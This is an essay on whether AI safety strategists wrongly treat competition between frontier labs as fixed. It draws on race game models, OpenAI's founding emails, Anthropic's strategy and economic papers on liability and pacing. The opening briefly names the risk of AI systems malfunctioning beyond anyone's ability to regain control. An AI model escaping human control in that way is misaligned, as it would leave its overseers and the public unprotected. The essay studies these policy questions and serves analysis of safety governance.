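# Does AI safety thought treat market competition and race dynamics as natural facts?

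## What would it mean to treat competition as a natural fact?

AI safety is a field of research and policy that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts the risks into three groups. People may misuse AI, for example to attack computer networks or develop biological weapons. AI systems may malfunction, in the worst case so badly that nobody can regain control of them. Wide use of AI may also damage society more gradually, through lost jobs or weakened human judgement. Researchers in the field try to make AI systems behave as intended, test them for dangerous abilities, and study what rules companies and governments should follow.

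The systems that worry them most come from a few frontier laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The best-known American ones are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) recounts that all five, along with the chip maker Nvidia, signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September 2026. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI compete with the American laboratories.

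Many safety strategists start from this competition and ask what anyone can do given that it exists. Critics answer that law, finance and government policy produced the competition. They accuse the strategists of naturalization, which means treating an arrangement that people made and could change as a fixed fact of nature. Whether the charge is fair depends on what a given strategist has asserted, because a remark such as "the labs are in a race" can mean several different things.

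### The race argument in numbers

Race dynamics are the pressure on rival developers to move faster, and with less care, than each would choose without competition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, gives the usual argument. One company cuts its safety testing to release sooner. This improves its expected market position and worsens its competitors' positions, so they cut their testing too. They all end up in roughly the same relative positions as before, but with less safety work than any of them wanted.

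In a simple invented example, two firms compete for sales worth 100 units, and each must choose between careful and fast development. If they choose the same pace, they split the sales evenly. If only one rushes, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each decision to rush also adds 40 units of expected accident losses (the chance of an accident multiplied by its cost). Each firm bears 20 of those units, because an accident at one firm frightens the customers of both. In the table, Firm A's result comes first in each cell.

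| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is careful | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| Firm A is fast | 60, 0 | 10, 10 |

If B is careful, A gets 60 by rushing and 50 by taking care. If B rushes, A gets 10 by rushing and nothing by taking care. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. Both rush and get 10 each, although both would have gotten 50 by taking care. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own choice. It is also a collective action problem, because all would gain if everyone showed restraint, but each gains more by rushing.

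The problem is that a firm that rushes bears only half of the expected accident damage. It gains 30 units of sales, all taken from its rival, and loses 20 in expected accidents, while the rival bears the other 20 units of damage. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit of someone's action that falls on others and that the person acting does not count. Gan uses the term "hazard externality" for the AI case, in which each laboratory gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. The two invented firms bear all the damage between them, but real AI accidents and abuses also hurt outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of people whose faces appear in sexual images made without their consent.

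Safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost, delay or loss of performance that comes from making an AI system safe rather than merely capable. In the example, the tax is a delay that reduces a firm's sales by 30 units whatever the other firm does.

Now suppose that a court makes any firm that rushes pay for all the accident losses it causes. Rushing still wins 30 units of sales but now costs 40. A firm that rushes alone ends with 40, less than the 50 it would have had by staying careful. A careful firm facing a fast one keeps its 20 units of sales and would have only 10 if it rushed too. Both firms therefore stay careful, though they are as selfish as before and still compete for the same customers. An enforceable rule that held both to the careful pace would reach the same result directly. In AI policy, such a deliberate limit on how fast frontier capabilities advance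 is called pacing.

Economists would describe the difference between the two versions in terms of exogenous quantities, which the modeller sets from outside, and endogenous quantities, which the model explains. The firms' decision to rush is endogenous, while the division of accident losses and the market structure (how many firms there are, who owns them, how easily others enter, and what they may profit from) are exogenous. Gan's model works similarly on a larger scale. It starts with three laboratories and an assumed prize, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research. Gan then varies the number of laboratories and asks what would happen if they all published their findings at once. Every model holds some quantities fixed, but this does not imply that they are fixed in the world, and they may be exactly what the modeller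 wants policymakers to change.

### Four claims that travel together

Someone who brings up the race in an argument about strategy may be making any of these claims:

1. Competition between AI developers exists.
2. It pushes them towards speed over care.
3. Nobody can change it in time.
4. Safety plans should therefore take it as given.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI developers compete. The claim that competition makes them less careful is empirical, and the sources make it with varying confidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that companies that delay a release for more testing risk losing customers to less cautious ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that choices which are rational for each competitor can leave everyone less safe, but rejects the idea that competition always reduces safety, since legal liability, coordination and the commercial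 value of reliable products can change the result. In a mathematical model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), competition among the businesses that build on a language model generally raises investment in safety. Those businesses are the laboratories' customers, so the finding is limited evidence about competition between the laboratories themselves.

A person can accept that competitive pressure is strong and still think it can be changed. Grey and Segerie do something close to this when they ask why drug companies, which also compete hard to reach the market first, seldom race to the bottom on safety. They answer that regulators refuse unproven drugs, courts impose heavy damages, and doctors, patients and insurers prefer medicines with a good record. They write that AI development currently lacks these stabilizing mechanisms. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development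 in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were losing chose the unsafe option more often, and concludes that governance may need to change the incentives. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, includes a suggestion that developers could jointly own an insurance company and police one another through it.

Someone can believe that nobody can change the competition in time without believing that competition is natural. They might hold that legislators created every pressure on AI companies and still doubt that legislators will act soon enough, because major laws take years to pass while AI capabilities improve from month to month. Whether anyone can change the competition in time may also depend on who is competing. A government can impose a liability rule on two companies in its territory, but no comparable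 authority can impose one on two rival states.

Even if competition is hard to change, trying to change it may be worthwhile. A reform with a modest chance of success may be worth pursuing if it would prevent a great deal of harm. People may also plan around competition for reasons other than the difficulty of changing it. An engineer who designs safety tests, for example, may take the race as given because changing it is someone else's job.

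Descriptive realism means reporting a pressure as it now operates, without claiming that it is right or permanent. This does not treat the pressure as a natural fact. A shipping company plans each voyage around the tides and the harbour fees, and it can change neither on the day of sailing. The town council can change the fees, though, and a manager who thought them as fixed as the tides would be mistaken. A safety strategist makes the corresponding mistake by moving from "this is how the companies now behave" to "any plan must assume that they will go on behaving like this" without any argument about whether anyone could change the causes.

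### The idea in social theory

The complaint that people mistake their own arrangements for nature is much older than AI. In *Capitalist Realism* (2009), the British cultural critic Mark Fisher used the title phrase to mean a widespread sense that capitalism is the only viable system and that it is "now impossible even to imagine a coherent alternative to it". In a summary for the magazine *STRIKE!*, quoted in the blog post *What Is Capitalist Realism?*, Fisher described it as both a belief that capitalism has no realistic alternative and an attitude of resignation in which people can only accommodate themselves to it. The same distinction applies to the AI race, since a strategist can fall into the habit of accommodating the race without ever having examined the belief that it cannot be changed.

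Fisher was writing about capitalism as a whole, but the charge against AI safety can be much narrower. The work of Roberto Unger, a Brazilian philosopher and legal scholar at Harvard, fits the narrower charge better. In *False Necessity*, first published in 1987, Unger (2004) tries to explain established social arrangements without denying that they are contingent, meaning that they could have been otherwise. People suffer from the illusion of false necessity when they "mistake present society for possible humanity", a line that the legal scholar Susan Marks (2009) quotes in *False Contingency*.

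In a talk for Big Think, Unger traced the illusion to three beliefs: that history offers a closed list of social systems, that each system is an indivisible whole, and that laws govern the order in which one follows another. The belief in indivisibility bears most directly on AI. Someone who holds it may think that stopping a race between laboratories requires abolishing capitalism, see no prospect of that, and settle for softening the race's effects. Unger answers that structural change can happen piece by piece. Zhiyuan Cui, introducing Unger's social theory, writes that a market economy has no single built-in set of laws, and that the present Western rules of property and contract came out of political struggles. If so, a country could keep its markets and still change the liability or ownership rules under which its AI companies compete.

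The pressures can be real even if they are not natural facts. In *Illusions of Necessity in the Economic Order* (1978), Unger discussed several features of the American economy that seemed immovable, and wrote that each image of necessity both acknowledged a truth and distorted it. In the Social Science Bites interview *Roberto Mangabeira Unger on What is Wrong with the Social Sciences Today* (2014), he comes close to descriptive realism when he says he wants social scientists to understand why existing arrangements prevail "without vindicating their necessity or their authority". He also complains that people now call a proposal realistic merely because it is close to what already exists.

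Marks warns against the opposite error, which she calls false contingency. Critics who have shown that people made an arrangement may forget that circumstances limit what anyone can do about it. She writes that things can be contingent "without being random, accidental, or arbitrary". Her point applies to critics of AI safety as much as Unger's applies to its strategists. Proving that investors and legislators created the race does not show that a reformer could stop it by next year.

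### Three tests for a text

Three questions help to tell naturalization from realism in any piece of writing on AI strategy:

- Does the author say what produces the competition?
- Does the author treat any of those causes as changeable?
- Does the author compare the cost of changing them with the cost of adapting to them?

The three tests suit writing that recommends a strategy. A technical paper that mentions the race once, to explain why its method must use few resources, would fail all three without making a mistake.

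An author has to explain causes more specifically than by citing "incentives". They might name unclear liability, investors' terms for funding, or a government's wish to stay ahead of a rival state. They might also ask why companies are racing towards this kind of AI at all. According to the theory of directed technical change, prices, market size and policy determine which technologies get invented, so a race's goal has causes, as does its speed. One worked example is enough to meet the requirement on changeability, such as Grey and Segerie's comparison with the drug industry. An author may meet both requirements and still conclude that adaptation is the better plan.

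Comparing the costs is harder, but the example of the invented firms can illustrate how to do it. When both rush, they end with 20 units between them; when both are careful, they have 100. A liability rule that makes both careful is therefore worth 80. If engineers could instead halve the accident losses from rushing, the two firms would go on racing and end with 60 between them, a gain of 40. If the two projects cost the same and only one can go ahead, the liability rule is the better choice whenever its chance of success is more than half that of the engineering. The engineering would also make rushing more tempting, doubling its advantage over taking care from 10 units to 20.

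Reforms also have continuing drawbacks once they are in place. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* notes that audits and fines raise safety spending without public money but may slow the adoption of AI, while subsidies raise both safety spending and profits at the government's expense. If a strategist takes competition as given after weighing these drawbacks, and the odds of winning the reform at all, against the likely results of adapting to competition, other people can check the reasoning.

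## How did competition become a premise of AI safety strategy?

Some writers on AI safety use competition only to explain why anyone would build a dangerous system. An AI that pursues broad goals of its own, with nobody able to veto what it does, is an obvious risk, so a sceptic may ask why a developer would make one. According to *Automating supervision of AI delegates*, the main reason is that more autonomous AI will bring "competitive economic or political advantage". Researchers have also used competition to decide which safety methods are worth developing, and founders have used it to justify starting new AI companies. Their reasoning depends on the premise that other people will not stop developing AI.

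### The alignment tax

An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what people want. Contributors to the forum LessWrong use "alignment tax" to mean what developers give up to make a system aligned, including money, time, computing power and performance. For example, a safe model that had to write two answers and keep the better one to match an unsafe model's quality would cost about twice as much to run. If the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If alignment destroyed all of a system's performance, people would have to choose between unaligned AI and no useful AI. LessWrong's contributors expect the tax to fall somewhere between these extremes.

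In his talk *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, distinguishes two responses to the tax. People can find the will to pay it, or researchers can reduce it, either by advancing kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. On the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, the first response also includes coordination that would let whole groups pay the tax.

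In the previous section's two-firm example, the tax was 30 units of sales, and paying it saved a firm only 20 in accident losses. The court's liability rule made the tax worth paying by raising that saving to 40, and engineers could have achieved the same result by cutting the tax below 20. The responses also complement each other. If engineers cut the tax only to 25, the firms would still rush, but a fine of just over 5 units would stop them, compared with just over 10 at the original tax.

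Christiano set a stricter standard in the essay *Desiderata for AI alignment*, where he said he was most interested in algorithms that are "secure, competitive, and scalable". He thought most research programmes very unlikely to produce them. A competitive algorithm, in this sense, is one that makes a safe system about as useful and as cheap as an unsafe one. The case for insisting on this has three steps:

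1. Safety methods usually cost something.
2. *Some developers will refuse to pay more than a little, and nobody will be able to make them.*
3. Their unsafe systems would then do great harm or push the safe ones aside.

The step in italics assumes that others will not stop. Without that assumption, people might accept a method that added 30% to the cost of every system, much as they accept the cost of brakes on cars. Christiano stated the assumption plainly, and wrote that he would rather people attacked the strong forms of his requirements than quietly accepted milder ones. The requirement is also useful to people who reject the assumption, because a cheaper method makes any agreement or law easier to pass. It does damage only when researchers use it to reject expensive methods that a law could have made everyone adopt.

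### A method that comes too late

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) splits the requirement that a system be competitive into three. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is about as cheap to build and run, and date-competitive if its makers can finish it sooner than the rivals or not much later. How much each kind matters depends on the contest. Kokotajlo imagined a case in which AI improves extremely fast within a single project, so the first project to reach a certain level gains a decisive advantage. In that case, a project would lose to its only rival if its system took 100 days longer to build, even if the system were twice as capable and half the price.

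He then rated several safety proposals, calling his ratings "mere hot takes". He considered value learning, which trains advanced AI systems to have human values, very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but he suspected it was harder to get right than the alternatives and therefore slower. He rated iterated distillation and amplification, which trains AI systems to imitate humans and then scales them up, as less competitive on cost and performance but reasonably competitive on date.

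Suppose that value learning is the project that needs the extra 100 days. In the fast scenario, a strategist would reject it in favour of amplification, even though value learning produces the cheaper and more capable system. In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, where AI agents take over the economy over several decades, value learning is the better choice because there is time to get it right. The method is the same in both scenarios, but the strategist rejects it in the first because of a forecast that the rival project will not wait 100 days and that no government or agreement will make it wait. That forecast may well be correct, but it is about politics, and it is easy to miss when it appears as one entry in a technical comparison of methods.

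Kokotajlo used his categories to examine a more general worry that if aligned AI systems must compete with unaligned ones, at least some of the unaligned ones will cut ethical corners and gain an advantage. He replied that the advantage might be small. Even small advantages would have time to decide the outcome of a very slow contest, while in a very fast one nobody would have time to align anything, so he suggested that "perhaps we should hope for a scenario in between". He did not discuss how anyone might bring that about, and the post more or less treats the speed of the race as outside anyone's control.

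### OpenAI and "someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. His answer, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, was "almost definitely not". If it was "going to happen anyway", he went on, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first, and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". His argument had roughly this form:

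1. *Nobody can stop humanity from developing AI.*
2. Google will probably get there first unless somebody else does.
3. A laboratory whose technology belonged to the world, through some sort of nonprofit, would be a better winner than Google.
4. Such a laboratory could recruit enough of the best researchers to compete.

Altman gave no reasons in the email for the first premise, which is very broad. Even if people cannot stop AI everywhere and for good, they may still be able to slow it, license it or decide who may profit from it. Altman expected some regulation, since he promised that the laboratory would comply with all of it and "aggressively support" it. A month later he suggested holding back a letter on regulation until the laboratory was running, and Musk agreed.

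Once the founders had joined the contest, they had to keep up with it. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was preparing large counteroffers to the new recruits, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote that without the best people in the world "we will get whipped by Deepmind". By June 2017 the co-founder Ilya Sutskever was reporting that the minimum computer cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times larger.

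In emails that OpenAI (2024) released in its own defence, Musk wrote in January 2018 that the organisation was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". That December he told his former colleagues that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed billions every year. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control. But the founders had not entirely accepted that they had to race. In 2018 co-founder Greg Brockman told Musk that they should do their best to remain a nonprofit and that they would not destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". OpenAI's Charter of the same year promised to assist a careful rival that came close to building AGI first.

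Musk later sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* that a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours in May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the jury did not rule on the merits, so the trial did not settle whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit.

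Altman testified that OpenAI could raise the money it needed only through a for-profit structure, according to Axios's *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). On this account, OpenAI needed computing power to compete with Google, and the founders created the company to pay for it. But they also had other motives. Fortune (2026) quotes a private note from September 2017 in which Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" That month, he and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let the idea of financial returns two or three years away drive their decisions. This evidence shows that the founders considered their own interests when choosing among structures, and that Google's spending was only one of the pressures on them. It doesn't show that OpenAI could have matched Google on donations.

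Musk told the court that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which he said had all the money, computers and talent. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, report the judge's observation that Musk, despite the risks he described, was "creating a company that is in the exact same space". She meant xAI, which he launched in 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a witness for Musk, testified that the "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity. PC Gamer's coverage of his testimony, *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, describes a similar concern at Google DeepMind, the laboratory OpenAI's founders had set out to beat. People there worried "that they were in a race that they couldn't pull out of".

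### Anthropic and the race to the top

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and their case for building AI is more elaborate. The company set out much of it in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), where it argued that some of the most serious safety problems may appear only in very capable systems, so that researchers who never work with such systems cannot study them. Its leaders have added that a successful and careful company can set off a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices because customers, employees and governments come to expect them. The whole argument needs at least five premises:

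1. *Powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it.*
2. Good safety research requires access to the most capable models.
3. A company can afford such models only by selling AI products.
4. Rivals will adopt better safety practices if a leading company shows that they are compatible with commercial success.
5. These benefits outweigh whatever Anthropic adds to the speed of the race.

The first premise plays the same role as Altman's. The fourth differs because it treats competitors' behaviour as something a company can change. On this view, rivals will not stop, but they can become more careful. In the two-firm example, a careful firm facing a fast rival sold 30 fewer units than it would have by rushing. If customers cared enough about safety to restore more than 10 of those units, taking care would become the better choice for both firms, without any court or law. Whether real customers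 care that much is an empirical question, and so is the fifth premise, since a strong new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. Anthropic's safety policy, which it revised in 2026, is part of the evidence on how well the strategy holds up under commercial pressure.

OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on a form of the argument "if we do not, someone else will". It is most convincing when another developer would fully replace the one that stays out, because then staying out changes only who builds the AI. Usually the replacement is only partial, and an extra laboratory adds money, researchers and another rival. When several laboratories accept the argument, each can cite the others as evidence that AI is coming anyway, while its own work gives them the same evidence.

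### When markets make firms careful

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, also at OpenAI, worked out in detail how competition might weaken safety and what might prevent it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) begins with ordinary industries, where firms often take a good deal of care out of self-interest. Customers who know that a product is dangerous pay less for it or buy another, and the firm that sells it loses its reputation. Courts make firms compensate the people they injure. Regulators forbid some risks and fine firms for others. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, like Grey and Segerie, attribute the drug industry's caution to these forces.

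They give five reasons why the same forces may be too weak for AI:

- Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is. They could wait and see which products fail, but some failures may be irreversible.
- Developers and regulators have trouble judging it too, because neural networks are hard to interpret. An overconfident company may spend too little on safety without meaning to.
- Much of the harm falls on people who neither make nor buy the system, and the damage from a disaster could exceed anything a company or its insurer could pay.
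- Good regulation requires detailed technical knowledge and quick reactions, and AI companies can move to another country.
- If AI advances by a sudden leap, one company might gain a huge advantage before customers or courts could respond.

Competition then makes matters worse, because each company cuts its safety work in response to cuts by the others. Askell and colleagues say that solving this problem does not require ending competition, since companies could hold to a common safety standard and still compete over everything else.

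To find out when a company would hold to such a standard, the authors use a simple model. Let p be the probability, in one company's estimate, that the other will be careful. Let a be its payoff if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone rushes, and d if both rush. It should be careful when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

The payoffs in the two-firm example were a = 50, b = 0, c = 60 and d = 10. If p is the chance that the other firm will be careful, being careful is worth 50p and rushing is worth 50p + 10. Rushing is always worth 10 more, so trust alone gives a firm no reason to be careful. Now suppose the firms sign a contract under which a firm that rushes while the other is careful pays a penalty of 15. This lowers c to 45, and rushing becomes worth 35p + 10. A firm will now be careful if it thinks p is above two thirds.

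Askell and colleagues conclude from the inequality that companies cooperate more readily when they trust each other more (a higher p), gain more when everyone is careful (a higher a), lose less by being the only careful one (a higher b), gain less by cheating (a lower c), and expect a worse result if everybody cheats (a lower d). To bring about these conditions, the researchers suggest that companies and others could correct false beliefs about how far their interests conflict, do safety research together, open more of their work to inspection, and reward high standards, for instance with early access to new computing hardware.

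In these terms, "if we do not, someone else will" is the belief that p is close to zero. A firm that believed this would rush even with the penalty in place, and a rival that saw it rush would have good reason to believe the same. The authors warn that distrust can reinforce itself in this way. They also write that treating companies as driven only by profit, as their own model does, "can be self-fulfilling". They think close competition between the leaders makes cooperation even harder, which counts against founding another frontier laboratory unless it would strongly influence the others.

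The paper's premises are more modest than those of the founding arguments. It concedes that being first may not matter much in AI, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. It says it analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios, and that the problem is far from certain to arise, or to last if it does. It traces the pressure to causes such as missing liability and poor information, and proposes ways to change some of them. This is descriptive realism by the first two tests in the previous section. The paper does less on the third test, since it does not estimate what its remedies would cost or how likely they are to succeed.

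### The premise in 2025 and 2026

In recent public statements about the AI race, the rival is more often a country than a company. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) collect several of these statements in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence, a comparison Altman had used nine years earlier for a nonprofit. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in favour of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A month later President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The commission, Zuckerberg and Trump all take the contest with China for granted and address only how to win it.

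Writers concerned with AI safety tend to state the premise of competition as a condition. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic called its strategy a bet that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", careful developers should be at the frontier. It also conceded that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse forecast a century of technological progress within a decade on a "default path", defined as one where people keep scaling AI "without collectively agreeing to slow down". This definition leaves open the possibility of such an agreement, so a strategist who plans only for the default path is also judging that agreement is too unlikely to be worth working for.

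Rendall and colleagues argue that the existence of an AI race does not justify racing. They point out that at most one country can win, and that if the winner loses control of its AI, nobody has won. They want the United States to work on safety both with other countries and on its own, so that it can take precautions without waiting for a rival's promise.

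## What do mathematical models of an AI race take as given?

A strategist can assume a race without describing it, but a mathematical modeller has to specify what the competitors want, what they can choose and what they know about each other. These assumptions limit which policies the model can help assess. For example, if the modeller fixes the prize for winning, the model cannot show what would happen if a government taxed that prize.

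### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their model has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- s is the level of safety precautions the team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
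- e is the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1.
- μ is the importance of capability compared with risk-taking.

A team's score is its capability, c, minus its level of safety, s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e ranges from 0, if the team values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

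A team that drops all its precautions raises its score by one point. If μ is 10, differences in capability usually matter far more than that point, but if μ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any team with complete precautions, whatever their capabilities.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In equilibrium, all the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, consider a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

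1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth s to the team, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the expected gain is ε × se/μ.
3. The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en). Since s cannot exceed 1, the teams take complete precautions whenever μ is at least en. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

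If μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose s = 1/5, and the chance is 80%. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5, then en = 1, where n is the number of teams, so both take complete precautions and there is no disaster.

When two hostile teams race, each has a one-in-two chance of winning with an AI that works half the time, so its expected payoff is 1/4. If both had taken complete precautions, each would have expected 1/2. This is the same collective action problem as in the two-firm example, except that these teams can choose any level of care between none and complete. They stop cutting precautions at one half because winning is worth less as the AI becomes more likely to fail.

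### When information makes the race more dangerous

The report's most surprising result concerns what happens when every team knows every other team's capability. If the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ, the second team can catch up by choosing a safety level Δ below the leader's. This stops being worthwhile once the leader has cut its safety to Δ/e, so a leader with a close rival takes large risks. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and its rival could draw level only by dropping all precautions.

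If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to the maximum of 1. Strong teams can afford to be careful, while weak ones gamble. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 5 | 0% | 5% | 19% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

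In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no team's capability, including their own. In the last row, where capability and enmity are both low, teams that know only their own capability run a greater risk than teams that know every team's capability.

Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, with e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with five teams. If every team could see the others' capabilities, the same change would raise the risk from about 10% to 22%.

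These results depend on the extreme assumption that even the smallest lead in score decides the race. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study races between states in which a small lead may only improve the odds of winning. They find that states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut corners when they learn that they are close. In their model, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless small leads are decisive. A government that relied on the earlier model might therefore encourage secrecy in a race where openness would have reduced the risk.

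### What the teams cannot choose

Armstrong and colleagues' model takes the prize for winning as given. In the model, teams cannot decline to race, no customer refuses an unsafe AI, and no court makes the winner pay for a disaster. Each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit, so a team can never find a precaution that also improves its AI.

They do discuss what people might change. They write that enmity is something "we can work on" by building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging into joint projects or agreeing on common aims. Merging also reduces the number of teams. They are less hopeful about changing μ, which they think depends largely on the technology, but they suggest favouring research paths on which risk-taking brings little advantage. They also mention agreements to move away from the Nash equilibrium, although the equations include no way to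 make or enforce one. The model treats some causes of the race as changeable, but it does not explain why being first is so valuable.

Later researchers have worked on some of the parts that the 2013 model left fixed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) reuses the set-up of capability, safety and enmity to study a promise by AI firms to share extraordinarily large profits, which makes the prize something that policy can change. In the original model, such a promise would work much like a reduction in enmity, because a losing team would get some benefit from its rival's success. For two teams with μ = 1, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 removed the danger entirely in that model.

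A model can also explain investment. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, treats the AI boom as a contest in which the winner takes most of the revenue, which leads firms to invest too much relative to what society gets back. On this account, the enormous sums that AI companies spend are partly a result of the race, so citing them to show that nobody could slow it mistakes an effect of the race for an independent cause.

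### Racing for something with a negative value

In the 2013 model, each new team brings its own capability. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead ask what happens when more firms divide a fixed pool of resources. Each firm splits its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which reduces the chance of catastrophe. As the number of firms grows, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

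Below a critical market size, a firm in the model can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Above that size, the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from their policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win.

An invented example shows how this can be rational. A firm values winning safely at 100, a catastrophe at −200 and everything else at 0. AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever builds it. If the firm wins, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. If a rival wins, it is −0.4 × 200 = −80. The firm would rather nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it would rather be the one. This is the argument "if we do not, someone else will" from the previous section, and it depends on the same premise, that someone will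 build AGI anyway. If the firm's withdrawal meant that nobody built AGI, withdrawing would be worth 0 and racing −20.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the danger reverses at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because developers can then spend more on both safety and capabilities. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. When there are few firms, a cap on computing power could do harm. The researchers also see merit in a government project that puts safety before speed, because it could provide a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more cautious.

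Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues treat much of the market structure as something policy can change, including how many firms there are, what they can spend and whether the state competes with them. But they assume from the start that firms see enormous value in being first.

### When danger makes firms slow down

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that self-interest would not restrain competing firms, even if a disaster would end the whole industry and every firm's profits. Because everyone bears the cost of a catastrophe, each firm faces that cost whether or not it races. The cost therefore cancels out of the firm's decision, which then depends on the fear that a rival will get there first. But the cost cancels only if the danger is the same whatever the firm does. If a firm can reduce the danger by slowing down, the cost of catastrophe gives it a reason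 to do so.

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have published two models of an AI race in which two firms watch each other and react over time. The earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that each firm advances at a constant speed until it stops for good. In the model, the danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning from what they have already built.

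How far the firms take development depends partly on how much the market rewards a lead. In one example, a parameter γ sets how strongly a firm's market share depends on being ahead. With γ = 0, the two firms split the market evenly whatever they do, and for one set of illustrative values, development stops after about 1.0 unit of time. With γ = 1 and everything else unchanged, including how dangerous the technology is, it stops somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5 units.

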